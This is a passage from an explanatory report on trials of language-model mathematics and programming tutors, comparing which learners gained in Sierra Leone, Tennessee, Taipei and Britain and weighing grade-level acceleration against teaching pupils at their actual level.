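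SHAPE leaves the decision to the tutor but supplies a perfect profile. A real tutor has to estimate the profile, and diagnosis from conversation is often wrong. If the tutor's profile were right 60% of the time and every wrong profile led to a useless lesson, GPT-5's 88% would fall to 53%. The loss might be smaller, because some wrong profiles would still lead to a useful lesson.

A single reply also can't show whether a tutor stays at the right level. Adak and colleagues describe research on Spanish tutoring in which models drifted from the requested proficiency level over long conversations. A tutor could begin with the boy's subtraction and return to grade-level algebra a few messages later, before he was ready. It could also keep drilling him on negative numbers after he had understood them. A benchmark with a fixed student profile would miss both mistakes because the student's knowledge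 never changes.

Few studies follow adaptation from diagnosis to results. Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies, of which 20 had an explicit model of what the learner knew and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only 9 studies combined such a model with actions based on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome, which could be as modest as finishing the task. Just 10 studies measured what people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others had different aims, so these figures are not failure rates. But for the boy in the example, the result that matters is whether he can solve a new equation with a negative number a few weeks later, without the tutor.

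## Trials of language-model tutors and which learners gained

Several research groups have given language-model tutors to pupils and then tested the pupils without the tutor. In most of these trials, the pupils learned more on average than a comparison group. But it is hard to tell from an average how much pupils who are years behind learned, and their results may depend on how the level of the work was set. In some trials a teacher following the syllabus set it, and in others a placement test or an algorithm did.

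### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and the education technology group Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 grade 7 and 8 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads pupils through a problem with questions. They asked teachers in these classes to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

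The lesson set the level of the work. The teacher introduced a topic and gave the class a starter prompt to type. Pupils then worked in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer, and the class discussed what they had learned. The training showed teachers how to include the pupils' grade in the prompt so that Gemini would pitch its replies to that grade, and some teachers had pupils type in their grade at the start. When Gemini drifted to another topic, one teacher told pupils to retype the original topic so that everyone learned the same thing.

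Gemini could still adjust its help within the topic. About 76% of its messages contained a question that led towards the next step, while 2% gave a solution outright. Gemini could give a pupil who didn't know her times tables a smaller step in a ratio problem, but her class would still be working on ratios.

At the end, pupils in the Gemini classes were 0.258 SD ahead in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Their classes had used Gemini for about 15 hours on average. Some had used it for more than 24 hours, roughly their whole mathematics timetable for eight weeks, so part of the gain may have come from extra lessons.

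Stronger pupils gained more. For a pupil whose starting score was x SD above average, the estimated effect was

effect = 0.250 + 0.195x

This gives an estimated gain of 0.25 SD for an average pupil, 0.45 SD for a pupil who started 1 SD above average, and about 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. The last figure is a linear extrapolation from the pattern across all pupils, not a separate measurement of weak ones. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.30 SD, so weak pupils may have gained as much as the average pupil or nothing at all. Mindspark, which used a test to place each pupil, raised the scores of weak and strong pupils by similar amounts.

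### Why stronger pupils may have gained more

Curriculum mismatch is an obvious explanation, as it was for the Kenyan textbooks. One teacher in Sierra Leone said that some pupils didn't know their times tables, and such pupils may learn little from questions about ratios, however gradual the sequence. But the researchers did not vary the level of the lessons, and several other explanations are possible.

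The difference between stronger and weaker pupils was partly a difference between grades. The effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. Both grades took the same test, and grade 8 pupils presumably started with higher scores, so anything that made the lessons work better in grade 8 would look like an advantage for stronger pupils. Alternatively, the lessons may have failed in grade 7 because those pupils were weaker. The trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to separate these possibilities or to be confident that Gemini did any harm.

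In focus groups after the trial, teachers mostly blamed reading. Eleven said pupils struggled to read Gemini's replies or write clear questions, and three complained that the replies were too long. The LearnLM Team also suspects that reading, digital skills and motivation are the main barriers. However, the effect of the lessons did not rise with pupils' scores on a reading test (the estimate was −0.027 SD for each additional SD of reading skill, with a standard error of 0.061). Working in pairs may have helped weaker readers, since the better reader could read for both. Poor reading may well have lowered everyone's gains, but it doesn't seem to explain why pupils who were good at mathematics gained more.

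Sharing a device could have had the opposite effect in mathematics. Nine teachers described pairing a strong pupil with a weak one, and the strong pupil may have done most of the thinking. The researchers told pupils to swap between typing and taking notes each lesson, but the pupil who typed was not necessarily the one who worked out the answer. The researchers could not link the saved conversations to individual pupils' scores, so the conversations don't show whether sharing had this effect.

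Digital skill is harder to assess. Two teachers reported that many pupils could not type or use a tablet at first, which would have slowed them down whatever their level in mathematics. Pupils seemed to learn how to use the tutor. Conversations in which they mainly wanted the answer made up 25% of messages in the first week, compared with about 5% over the whole trial.

The test may also have missed some of what weak pupils learned. Half of its questions covered the topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered other work from grades 7 and 8 along with basics from earlier grades. Progress far below grade level would therefore have been hard to detect, as it was in the Mindspark pupils' school exams. But these lessons were not designed to teach lower-grade material, so weak pupils probably made fewer gains of this kind than the Mindspark pupils did.

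Curriculum mismatch therefore remains a plausible explanation, and fits the pattern better than reading does, but the trial can't establish it.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had similar results. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From chalkboards to chatbots*, tested six weeks of after-school English sessions in which teachers guided secondary school pupils in using Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on GPT-4. English scores rose by 0.23 SD. Pupils at all starting levels benefited, but those with better earlier results gained more. The gains among weaker pupils suggest that they can still benefit from lessons based on the curriculum. This may not hold in mathematics, where a single missing prerequisite can prevent a pupil from learning a whole topic.

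### Placement by a test in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were all in grades 6 to 8 and had at some point been placed in remedial mathematics, which the schools taught in small groups for 25 to 40 minutes a day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available to help. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

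Khan Academy imported each pupil's latest scores on MAP, a test with a vertical scale that all pupils in the district take three times a year. It used the scores to choose exercises and videos at the pupil's level, separately for algebra, number, geometry and statistics, and teachers could then adjust these choices. The grade 8 girl who never understood fractions could work on much earlier material in number than in geometry. Khanmigo appeared in a chat window beside the exercises, where it gave hints and asked questions instead of giving answers.

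The gain was about 0.06 SD per school year. It was 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. These are intention-to-treat effects, averaged over a group that includes many pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a pupil who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year gained 0.14 SD. The software cost about $15 per pupil per year.

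The Tennessee gain looks small beside some others. In Ghana, according to a summary by Oreopoulos and Low, two sessions a week with Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor, raised scores by about 0.36 SD in a trial at eleven schools. But the comparison pupils in Tennessee already had small-group teaching, and 14 of the 18 schools also gave them practice software, some of it adaptive. The Tennessee trial therefore compared the program with other remedial help. It did not compare placing pupils by a test with teaching them at their enrolled grade.

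It is also unclear whether Khanmigo contributed anything. Each hour of practice raised scores by an estimated 0.0072 SD. A separate study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found hourly gains of 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where pupils mastered skills most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that practice alone could account for the gain. The 0.0072 SD estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful contribution from the tutor, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.015 SD.

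Comparisons among the pupils who had the program also suggest that practice mattered more than conversations with Khanmigo. Each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a score 0.015 SD higher. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, the number of conversations made no difference. But pupils who master more skills differ in many ways from those who master fewer, and if a conversation helped a pupil master a skill, its benefit would be counted under skills mastered.

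In Tennessee, weak and strong pupils seemed to benefit about equally. The effect per term rose by only 0.013 SD for each additional SD of starting skill, compared with 0.195 SD in Sierra Leone. Placement by a test may explain the difference, but so may the much smaller average effect in Tennessee, which left less to distribute unequally. In Sierra Leone, the increase per SD was 78% of the effect on an average pupil. The same proportion in Tennessee would be about 0.04 SD, well within the 95% confidence interval for the increase there (−0.07 to 0.09 SD). Gains in Tennessee could therefore have been just as unequal, in proportion, without the trial detecting it.

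### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

In Sierra Leone and Tennessee, the tutor was part of a larger change to lessons. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all students the same tutor and varied only the problems they got. The trial was part of a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Half of the students got problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

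Students' skill was hard to estimate from their records. Beginners rarely write correct code at the first attempt, often because of a typing mistake, so Bayesian knowledge tracing would have shown no learning. Chung and colleagues' algorithm keeps a collection of possible descriptions of the student, each with a starting performance, a ceiling and a speed of learning. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the conversation with the tutor was, and the algorithm gives more weight to the descriptions that fit this evidence. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that leads to the best predicted performance and sets the first problem in it.

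On a written exam without devices, students who got the algorithm's choices scored 0.15 SD higher. The gain was 0.215 SD for beginners and 0.008 SD for those who already knew some Python. This is the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone, but the difference in gains could be due to chance, since the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14 SD for a difference of 0.21 SD.

The students also differed from the pupils who most need work matched to their level. According to The Hechinger Report, they had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated. The analysis left out about a quarter of participants, including those who dropped out, though similar shares dropped out of both groups. The students were also not behind, since the course was meant for beginners. Its fixed sequence started with easy problems, so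 it probably suited them much better than grade 8 equations suit a pupil at grade 4 level.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the algorithm's group spent longer on them. The Hechinger Report puts the difference at about three minutes per problem, or roughly an hour of practice per module compared with half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement. Well-chosen problems may have kept students working. But the researchers did not randomise how long students practised, and the algorithm set harder problems on average, which would take longer anyway.

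They tested difficulty more directly in a small pilot, where they assigned it at random. Harder problems were associated with higher exam scores among students who already knew some Python, but not among beginners, as one would expect if problems have to suit the learner's level. This is very weak evidence, however, because the pilot had only 28 students and the analysis included many other factors.

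### Tutors that step in after a mistake

Eedi's platform starts a tutoring conversation whenever a pupil gets the first question of a unit wrong. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* compares three kinds of help at this point among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to written hints or tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

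| Help after a wrong answer | Corrected the answer at the next attempt | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The result for the next unit is more informative, because a pupil can correct an answer with a lot of help and still not understand it. LearnLM's lead over written hints was very unlikely to be chance. Its lead over human tutors was less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. Supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes and edited the rest, so the trial tested a model and a human working together. The trial also did not test pupils again weeks later.

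Eedi's questions identify a pupil's misconception but not the grade level she is working at, and the units followed the curriculum. This works well for a pupil who has the prerequisites but has misunderstood one idea. A pupil who is years behind could get help with one misconception after another and still find the units too hard.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) tested another tutor that intervenes without being asked. More than 6,000 middle school pupils in Hamilton County spent one lesson on Numi, a mathematics practice platform, and took a short test about a week later. Their enrolled grade determined the topics. Grade 8 pupils, for example, practised either equations with variables on both sides or expressions with powers and square roots.

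The researchers randomly gave half of the pupils a language-model tutor. After a mistake, the tutor took the pupil through the solution step by step, while the other pupils just saw a worked solution. Separately, the researchers randomly chose half of the pupils to follow a mastery rule, which let them move on only after three right answers in a row.

The rule greatly increased practice but didn't improve results on a test a week later. Among pupils without the tutor, those under the rule completed 4.6 more questions in the first exercise than those who could move on freely, and the share who reached three in a row was 29 percentage points higher.

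Part of the problem may be that the rule changes how long a pupil practises but not the level of the questions. If she has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, the expected number of questions before she gets three in a row is

(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

This is about 5 questions when p is 80%, 14 when it is 50% and 155 when it is 20%. Pupils normally improve with practice, so the last figure is too high for anyone who is learning. But if a pupil lacks a prerequisite that the exercise doesn't teach, the rule can keep her on that exercise for the whole lesson. A rule that also sent her back to easier work after several wrong answers would avoid this.

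The tutor seemed to make practice under the rule more useful. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They also needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. These comparisons are not fully randomised, because the tutor also affected who made mistakes. On the test a week later, 40.2% of pupils with the tutor correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0% without it. The difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but there was almost no difference on a topic the pupils hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something.

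### Why pupils who are behind seldom ask for help

For most of the Tennessee trial, pupils had to click an icon to open Khanmigo, whereas Numi's tutor could help without waiting for a question. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to their work on the exercises. Of these pupils, 96% used Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

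When pupils did write, they rarely explained what was confusing them. Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions made up 39% of messages, and clicks on suggested prompts another 24%. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were minimal replies such as "idk" or off-topic messages, including requests for jokes.

One reason is that a stuck pupil often can't tell what she is missing. The girl who never understood fractions can ask how to solve 2x/3 = 8, but she is unlikely to ask what two thirds of something means. Chung told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know" and so can't ask the questions that would help them most.

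Asking for help also takes effort now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. Oreopoulos and Low point out that this is especially discouraging when a pupil is deciding whether to ask about one mistake on one problem. Skipping a single explanation does little harm, but a pupil who does so every day may never catch up. Oreopoulos and Low also mention habit and a general reluctance to seek help. A pupil who has been lost in mathematics for years may have little reason to expect the next explanation to make sense. If she has to type her question, weak reading and spelling make asking even harder, as the teachers in Sierra Leone found.

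All the pupils in the Tennessee trial were in remedial classes because they found mathematics difficult, so the figures don't show that weak pupils ask for help less often than strong ones. Some pupils probably didn't need to ask, since they can correct a slip themselves. But it is hard to believe that pupils who struggle with mathematics needed no explanation in five out of six sessions with a mistake.

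Pupils have made little use of other tutors too. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils used an AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme called for two 30-minute sessions. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports somewhat better use of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Arizona could talk to aloud. Teachers chose the problems, and half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two a week, but only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week or more. The pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been keener to begin with.

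A tutor that waits for questions therefore doesn't help a pupil who is behind when she is stuck, and it gets very little evidence about her level. Even an excellent method of diagnosis can't work if she never starts a conversation. Preference training won't fix this by itself, because raters compare replies to messages, and they have nothing to compare when a pupil sends none.

Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to get pupils to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, either overall or after mistakes. Khan Academy later redesigned Khanmigo to become active during practice without waiting for the pupil.

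Numi went further by making the tutor part of the exercise. Pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule went through an average of 2.3 guided solutions after mistakes in the first exercise alone, and 42% typed at least one message about the mathematics. As a result, they completed fewer questions in the lesson. A tutor that interrupts after every mistake would waste the time of pupils who could have corrected themselves.

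More use also does not guarantee more learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use an adaptive reading program. The children used it more but did not read better. Barshay also describes a trial at the University of Maryland in which researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Students in those courses became less engaged and got lower grades.

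An algorithm that chooses the next problem avoids some of these difficulties because it can get information about a pupil from her work, even if she never asks anything. Pupils in Tennessee also got exercises near their level whether or not they wrote to Khanmigo, which may be why they learned something from the program even though they mostly ignored its tutor.

### What comparing the trials can't show

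In the three trials that compared effects by starting skill in mathematics or programming, weaker learners seem to do better when something other than the syllabus sets the level.

| Trial | What set the level | What the comparison group had | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Lesson for the enrolled grade | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 SD | Stronger pupils |
| Tennessee | MAP scores | Other remedial teaching and software | 0.06 SD a year | No clear difference |
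| Taipei | Algorithm, within one course | Same tutor, problems in a fixed order | 0.15 SD | Beginners, possibly by chance |

But the trials also differed in almost every other way. Pupils in Sierra Leone shared devices, those in Tennessee had individual exercises, and the Taipei students were volunteers learning to program. The comparison groups had quite different alternatives, and the tests covered different material. "Weak" meant a low score for the class in Sierra Leone, a low score among pupils who had all needed remedial help in Tennessee, and no experience of Python in Taipei. Any of these differences could produce the pattern in the table, and three trials are too few to separate them.

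A better test would give all pupils the same language-model tutor and randomly choose whether it taught each one at her actual level or her enrolled grade. De Barros and Ganimian ran this comparison with Mindspark, but their pupils used it too little for a clear result. Among the trials of language-model tutors described here, the one by Chung and colleagues came closest, since only the choice of problems differed between groups. Their pilot also assigned difficulty at random. However, in both the trial and the pilot, difficulty varied only within one Python course. The algorithm could give a struggling student an easier problem from the same module, but it could not go back to material from earlier grades, as a tutor would need to do for a grade 8 pupil who missed fractions in grade 4.

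## The case for keeping learners on grade-level content

Many American educators would keep the grade 8 girl on linear equations with her class rather than take her back to grade 4 fractions. They would teach her only the fractions she needs for the equations, when she needs them. They call this acceleration, and they think schools do far too much remediation, their term for reteaching long stretches of earlier grades.

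### Access to later courses

If the girl spends grade 8 on grade 4 material, she will see few linear equations, but she will need them for her next mathematics course and her exams. The exams are probably one reason Mindspark pupils' marks hardly improved. In the United States, the course at stake is often Algebra I, which pupils need for higher mathematics. Those who don't complete it are four times as likely to drop out of high school as those who pass, according to *Unlocking Algebra*, a report by TNTP, an education research and consulting organisation, and New Classrooms, which develops learning software. Pupils who fail algebra often have other difficulties, so algebra probably explains only part of this difference.

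Critics of keeping learners on grade-level content usually reply that a pupil can take a course without learning the material. Education Week (2008) describes a report by education researcher Tom Loveless on grade 8 pupils who were taking advanced mathematics but scored well below average for their grade. He compared compulsory grade 8 algebra to ordering every building to add a fiftieth floor, whatever its current height.

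More recent research supports part of each argument. The testing company NWEA analysed results from more than 50,000 children, and Education Week (2026) reports that those who were ready for algebra in grade 8 did better if they took it then than if they waited. For children who weren't ready, a year's delay might not be enough unless they were also taught the skills they lacked, such as fractions.

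### TNTP's study of assignments

The best-known evidence for grade-level work is TNTP's *The Opportunity Myth* (2018), which followed nearly 4,000 students in five American school systems. It concluded that these students spent more than 500 hours a year on assignments that were too easy for their grade and instruction that was not demanding enough. Former teachers rated 4,674 assignments, partly on whether they matched grade-level standards. A student's work counted as successful if at least 80% of it was right.

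TNTP's chief executive told Education Week (2018) that it was wrong to assume disadvantaged pupils couldn't do rigorous work. TNTP's *Technical Appendix* (2023) partly supports this. On grade-level assignments, the success rate was 45% in classes with low earlier scores and 52% in classes with high ones. It was 51% in classes made up mostly of pupils of colour and 54% in mostly white classes. The difference by income was larger, with 53% in the poorest classes and 69% in the richest. Many classes never got a grade-level assignment, so these figures may come mainly from classes whose teachers thought they could do the work.

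Among classes that started the year behind, those with more grade-appropriate assignments closed the gap with their peers by more than seven months of learning, according to TNTP's *New Research Follows 4,000 Students, Finds Most Are Missing Key In-School Resources*. TNTP counts 0.25 standard deviations as nine months of learning, so seven months is about 0.19 standard deviations.

TNTP found only a correlation between better assignments and higher test scores. It predicted each class's state test scores from its pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, then checked whether classes with better assignments beat the prediction by more. Teachers volunteered for the study and mostly chose which of their classes took part. Those who set harder work may also teach better in other ways, or they may set it when they see that a class is learning quickly. State tests cover grade-level content, so they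 would miss some of what a class learned from material from earlier grades.

Datnow (2019), an independent reviewer writing in *NEPC Review*, questions whether grade level is the best measure of what is challenging for every pupil in a mixed class. She also notes that TNTP was a consultant or service provider for some of the districts it studied.

### Wrong and biased placement

If a tutor places a pupil too low, she may do the easy work well and never have a chance to show that she could do more. TNTP found signs that this happens more often to low-income pupils. Among classes with the same earlier test scores, each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of low-income pupils was associated with assignments rated 0.32 standard deviations lower. TNTP's *Accelerate, Don’t Remediate*, a study of classes using the online mathematics platform Zearn, reports that pupils of colour and low-income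 pupils were more likely to get remediation, even after they had succeeded on grade-level content.

These are good reasons to distrust placement based on impressions and to test pupils, because a test can show that a child is ready for work her teacher would not have given her. For algebra, NWEA recommends that schools screen every pupil and automatically enrol those who are ready, while letting families opt out. Education Week (2025) reports that several states, including Texas, have moved toward this policy.

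Tests and language models can also place a pupil too low. A tutor could guard against this by regularly offering every pupil a grade-level problem and moving up those who can solve it. The check would take a few minutes, and an uncorrected mistake could set a pupil back a year.

### Permanence and stigma

Learners placed at a low level can also remain there. In Knox County, Tennessee, a decade of data showed that children who entered extra reading lessons tended to stay in them. A district official told Chalkbeat (2026) that these children were becoming "intervention lifers".

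Even successful teaching by level may not get pupils back to their enrolled grade. At the rate Mindspark pupils in Rajasthan were catching up, closing a four-grade gap in mathematics would take about 30 years. But the gap would probably have grown without the software, so extra lessons aren't necessarily holding a child back just because she stays in them for years.

The rule for leaving the lessons matters too. Knox County's children could leave once they reached the 40th percentile on a reading test. Under that rule, a child at the 15th percentile who learns as much as other children will stay there and can't leave, however well she eventually reads. A fixed standard, such as reading a grade 2 story, at least lets her leave when she has learned what the lessons teach.

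There is less evidence about stigma. A 13-year-old may be embarrassed to get work meant for a 9-year-old, and classmates can see who leaves the room for extra help. According to LA School Report, part of Zearn's appeal is that it can fill gaps without signalling to pupils that they are failing. Software that places pupils lower could also keep their level private. In Kenya, pupils near the middle of their grade learned no less in the lower class than in the upper one, but test scores don't measure how they felt about being there.

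### Jackson's trial of matching materials

Knox County responded by changing the materials used in the extra lessons. Tutors had been using separate reading programmes, which sometimes taught letter sounds in a different order from the classroom or used different names for the same thing. Chalkbeat's example is a "magic e" in one room and a "silent e" in the other. In *Creating Coherence*, Jackson and Shakeel (2025) tested whether children learned more when the tutor used the classroom's curriculum.

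The study randomly assigned 328 children in kindergarten to grade 3, all below the 40th percentile in reading, to tutoring with either the matching or the separate materials. Both groups had the same amount of tutoring. Among the 296 children with complete scores, those with matching materials finished 0.12 SD ahead, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. The advantage was 0.18 SD for the weaker half and 0.07 SD for the stronger half, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

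Certified teachers taught about 70% of the children with matching materials and 34% of the others, so better-qualified tutors might explain some of the gain. Jackson told Chalkbeat she hoped other researchers would repeat the trial with more children.

Supporters of acceleration cite this trial, but it did not compare grade-level work with easier work. The matching materials also let schools teach to a child's needs. In Tennessee SCORE's *Instructional Coherence for Literacy* (2025), a school leader described giving children the curriculum's diagnostic test and grouping them by the skills they lacked. A tutor could do the same for the grade 8 girl by teaching her grade 4 fractions with the words and diagrams her class uses for equations.

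Matching tutoring to the curriculum doesn't guarantee a gain either. A large tutoring programme in Nashville, with lessons designed to match classroom teaching, had mixed results (Education Week, 2024).

### Filling gaps when a task needs them

Acceleration depends on the idea that a pupil can learn most grade-level content without having learned everything taught before it. Education Week's *What's the Best Way to Address Unfinished Learning?* (2021) gives the example of a grade 3 class that missed parts of grade 2 and now has to divide 21 papers into 7 piles. A teacher who remediates might go back to adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, which is important but doesn't help much with this problem. A teacher who accelerates would start with the problem and stop only to teach what it needs, such as how to make equal groups.

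TNTP and Zearn used records from Zearn's platform to compare 3,700 classrooms that remediated with 2,300 that accelerated. Accelerated pupils completed 27% more grade-level lessons than pupils who had started at the same level but got remediation. This is weak evidence that they learned more. If two classes each complete 100 lessons, and one spends 21 of them on earlier grades while the other spends none, the second will complete 27% more grade-level lessons even if everyone learns at the same rate.

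Accelerated pupils also struggled less than those given remediation, but teachers may have chosen remediation for classes that were already in trouble. Zearn's *Catching Up and Moving Forward* partly addresses this by comparing the same pupils at different times. Struggling pupils completed twice as many grade-level lessons during acceleration as during remediation, and struggled less. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between pupils, but teachers may still assign remediation just when a pupil is most confused. Both studies also rely on Zearn's own records.

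In the one large randomised trial of this kind of software, *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, Pane, Doss and colleagues assigned 32 of 64 Texas schools to use Zearn. The software keeps pupils on roughly the same unit as their class and helps them with earlier material when they get stuck. When the class starts a new unit, Zearn recommends moving everyone on, including pupils who haven't finished the old one. The comparison schools mostly used programs that fill gaps from earlier grades first.

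After two years, pupils in the Zearn schools were 0.07 SD ahead on the state test, and those who had started below the state's grade-level standard were 0.10 SD ahead. Neither result is statistically significant. On a test that adapts to each pupil's level, the same two groups were 0.11 and 0.13 SD ahead. These results are significant, but they would not be after a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers had classed them as exploratory.

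The trial gives some support to grade-level software, especially because the comparison schools had their own software. But Pane and colleagues did not design the trial to separate the effect of grade-level content from that of Zearn's other features. The results also count slightly against the access argument, because the software was built around grade-level content but had its smaller effect on the grade-level test.

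Weak pupils spent about as much time on Zearn as strong ones but completed fewer grade-level lessons, even though they mostly attempted those rather than earlier ones. In interviews at four of the six schools the researchers studied closely, teachers doubted that Zearn worked for struggling pupils. The trial found no clear difference in effect between weak and strong pupils, but it was too small to detect a modest one.

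The trial also suggests how misleading a provider's own comparisons can be. Zearn had reported that Texas pupils who met its usage goals scored 0.33 SD higher on the state test than similar pupils who didn't. In the trial's second year, half the pupils met the goal for lessons. Even if the whole effect came from those pupils, it would average only about 0.14 SD each.

### One missing prerequisite or four missing years

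Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks how far behind the pupils are. The studies use very different definitions.

| Study | Pupils or classes counted as behind |
|---|---|
| TNTP, *The Opportunity Myth* | Classes averaging at least 0.5 SD below the state, which TNTP equates with 18 months |
| Pane and colleagues | Pupils below the state's grade-level standard, or roughly 70% of Texas pupils |
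| Jackson and Shakeel | Children in kindergarten to grade 3 below the 40th percentile in reading |
| TNTP and New Classrooms | Algebra pupils who had mastered at most 75 of 95 skills from earlier grades |
| Mindspark trial in Rajasthan | No cut-off, but grade 8 pupils averaged four grades behind in mathematics |

TNTP's definition of acceleration also assumes fairly small gaps. Slides in *Learning Acceleration & Defining*, from Washington, D.C.'s education office (OSSE), describe acceleration as adding a few lessons from earlier grades, whereas remediation usually takes a month or more. A few extra lessons aren't enough for a pupil who needs a term's work on fractions before she can follow equations. TNTP makes an exception for foundational reading skills, since a child who can't read words won't learn to by struggling through a grade-level text.

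The two sides have moved closer together. New Classrooms' *The Iceberg Problem* (2019) argued that policies favouring grade-level instruction might hold pupils back in the long run. New Classrooms later wrote *Unlocking Algebra* with TNTP. In it, TNTP denies that its own report, *The Opportunity Myth*, ever meant pupils should see only grade-level material.

Their joint study used records from more than 2,000 algebra pupils on New Classrooms' platform. For each algebra skill, the researchers identified up to three "key predecessors", the earlier skills that best predicted success on it. Pupils with gaps succeeded on 13% of attempts at an algebra skill when they had few of its prerequisites and none of the key ones. They succeeded on 31% when they had most of the prerequisites but fewer than half of the key ones, and on 58% when they had all the key ones. A pupil who lacks one or two key skills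 can therefore gain a lot from learning them quickly.

The researchers then simulated a year of extra practice, with 50 attempts per pupil.

| Practice | Success rate | New skills gained |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the grade where most gaps are | 45% | 12 |
| Algebra I skills only | 28% | 14 |
| Most advanced skills the pupil is ready for | 50% | 25 |

A 45% success rate over 50 attempts would be about 22 skills, but pupils in the first row gained only 12 because they already knew many of the skills they practised. This is a poor version of teaching by level, since a program that tested individual skills would skip the ones they knew. The grade-level practice was also a poor version of acceleration, because it didn't fill gaps in earlier skills. The results come from a simulation based on one provider's data, and no pupil was randomly assigned to any of the three approaches.

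Even the best approach looks slow for pupils who are far behind. Almost half of the algebra pupils started with 32 or fewer of the 95 earlier skills. TNTP and New Classrooms estimate that these pupils would need to learn about 60 new skills from extra lessons to materially improve their chance of passing the end-of-year test. At a success rate of 50%, that would take 120 attempts, more than twice as many as the simulation allowed.

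Most of the key skills came from grade 7 or later, which may make the problem look easier than it is. Jon Star, who studies mathematics learning at Harvard, told Education Week (2025) that he would like to know more about which skills from grades 5 to 7 matter. Those skills may matter most for a student who never understood fractions.

People still disagree about how a pupil like her should use limited time. An hour on fractions will probably teach her more mathematics than an hour on equations she can't follow. But if she has an important exam in two months, memorising how to solve a few standard equations may help her more in the short run. How much the exam should count depends partly on what would happen if she failed it.

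### Designs that combine the two

Teaching missed material within a grade-level unit, as Zearn and the Andhra Pradesh software do, suits pupils with a few gaps. Schools can set aside separate time for pupils with many. *Unlocking Algebra* recommends double periods of 80 to 90 minutes, with grade-level lessons for the whole class and extra time for each pupil's gaps. New Classrooms' *Unlocking Algebra Action Guide* (2026) adds that the extra work should lead directly towards grade-level mastery. Teaching at the Right Level divides the school day similarly.

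Separate time has to come from another subject or a longer day, and the girl may still learn nothing in the grade-level half. A tutor can reduce the waste by starting from what she can do and giving priority to earlier skills that the class will soon need. If equations are coming up, she should work on fractions of a quantity before the area of a rectangle, even if she is equally weak at both.

Researchers could compare these designs properly by randomly assigning pupils to one of three versions of the same tutor, each used for the same number of hours. One would teach grade-level content and repair gaps as they arose, another would teach only at the pupil's actual level, and the third would divide the time between the two. Pupils would need to use the tutor regularly for at least a year, since low use was the main weakness of the trial that turned off Mindspark's placement.

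Before the trial, the researchers should group pupils by how far behind they are: up to one grade, two or three, or four or more. Otherwise a benefit for pupils with small gaps could hide harm to those with large ones. They would need a test on a vertical scale as well as the school exam, and should follow pupils into their next course. They should also record how often pupils move up and ask them how they feel about their work.

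For two versions with equal numbers of pupils, a standard formula gives the number needed in each as

n = 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in SD, and R² is the share of the variation in final scores that earlier scores explain. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If d is 0.10 and R² is 0.5, n is 785. Three versions and three distance groups would require about 7,100 pupils, fewer than in the Texas trial, although that trial randomised whole schools and so could detect only larger effects. Showing that the advantage of one version over another differs by 0.10 SD between two distance groups would take twice as many.

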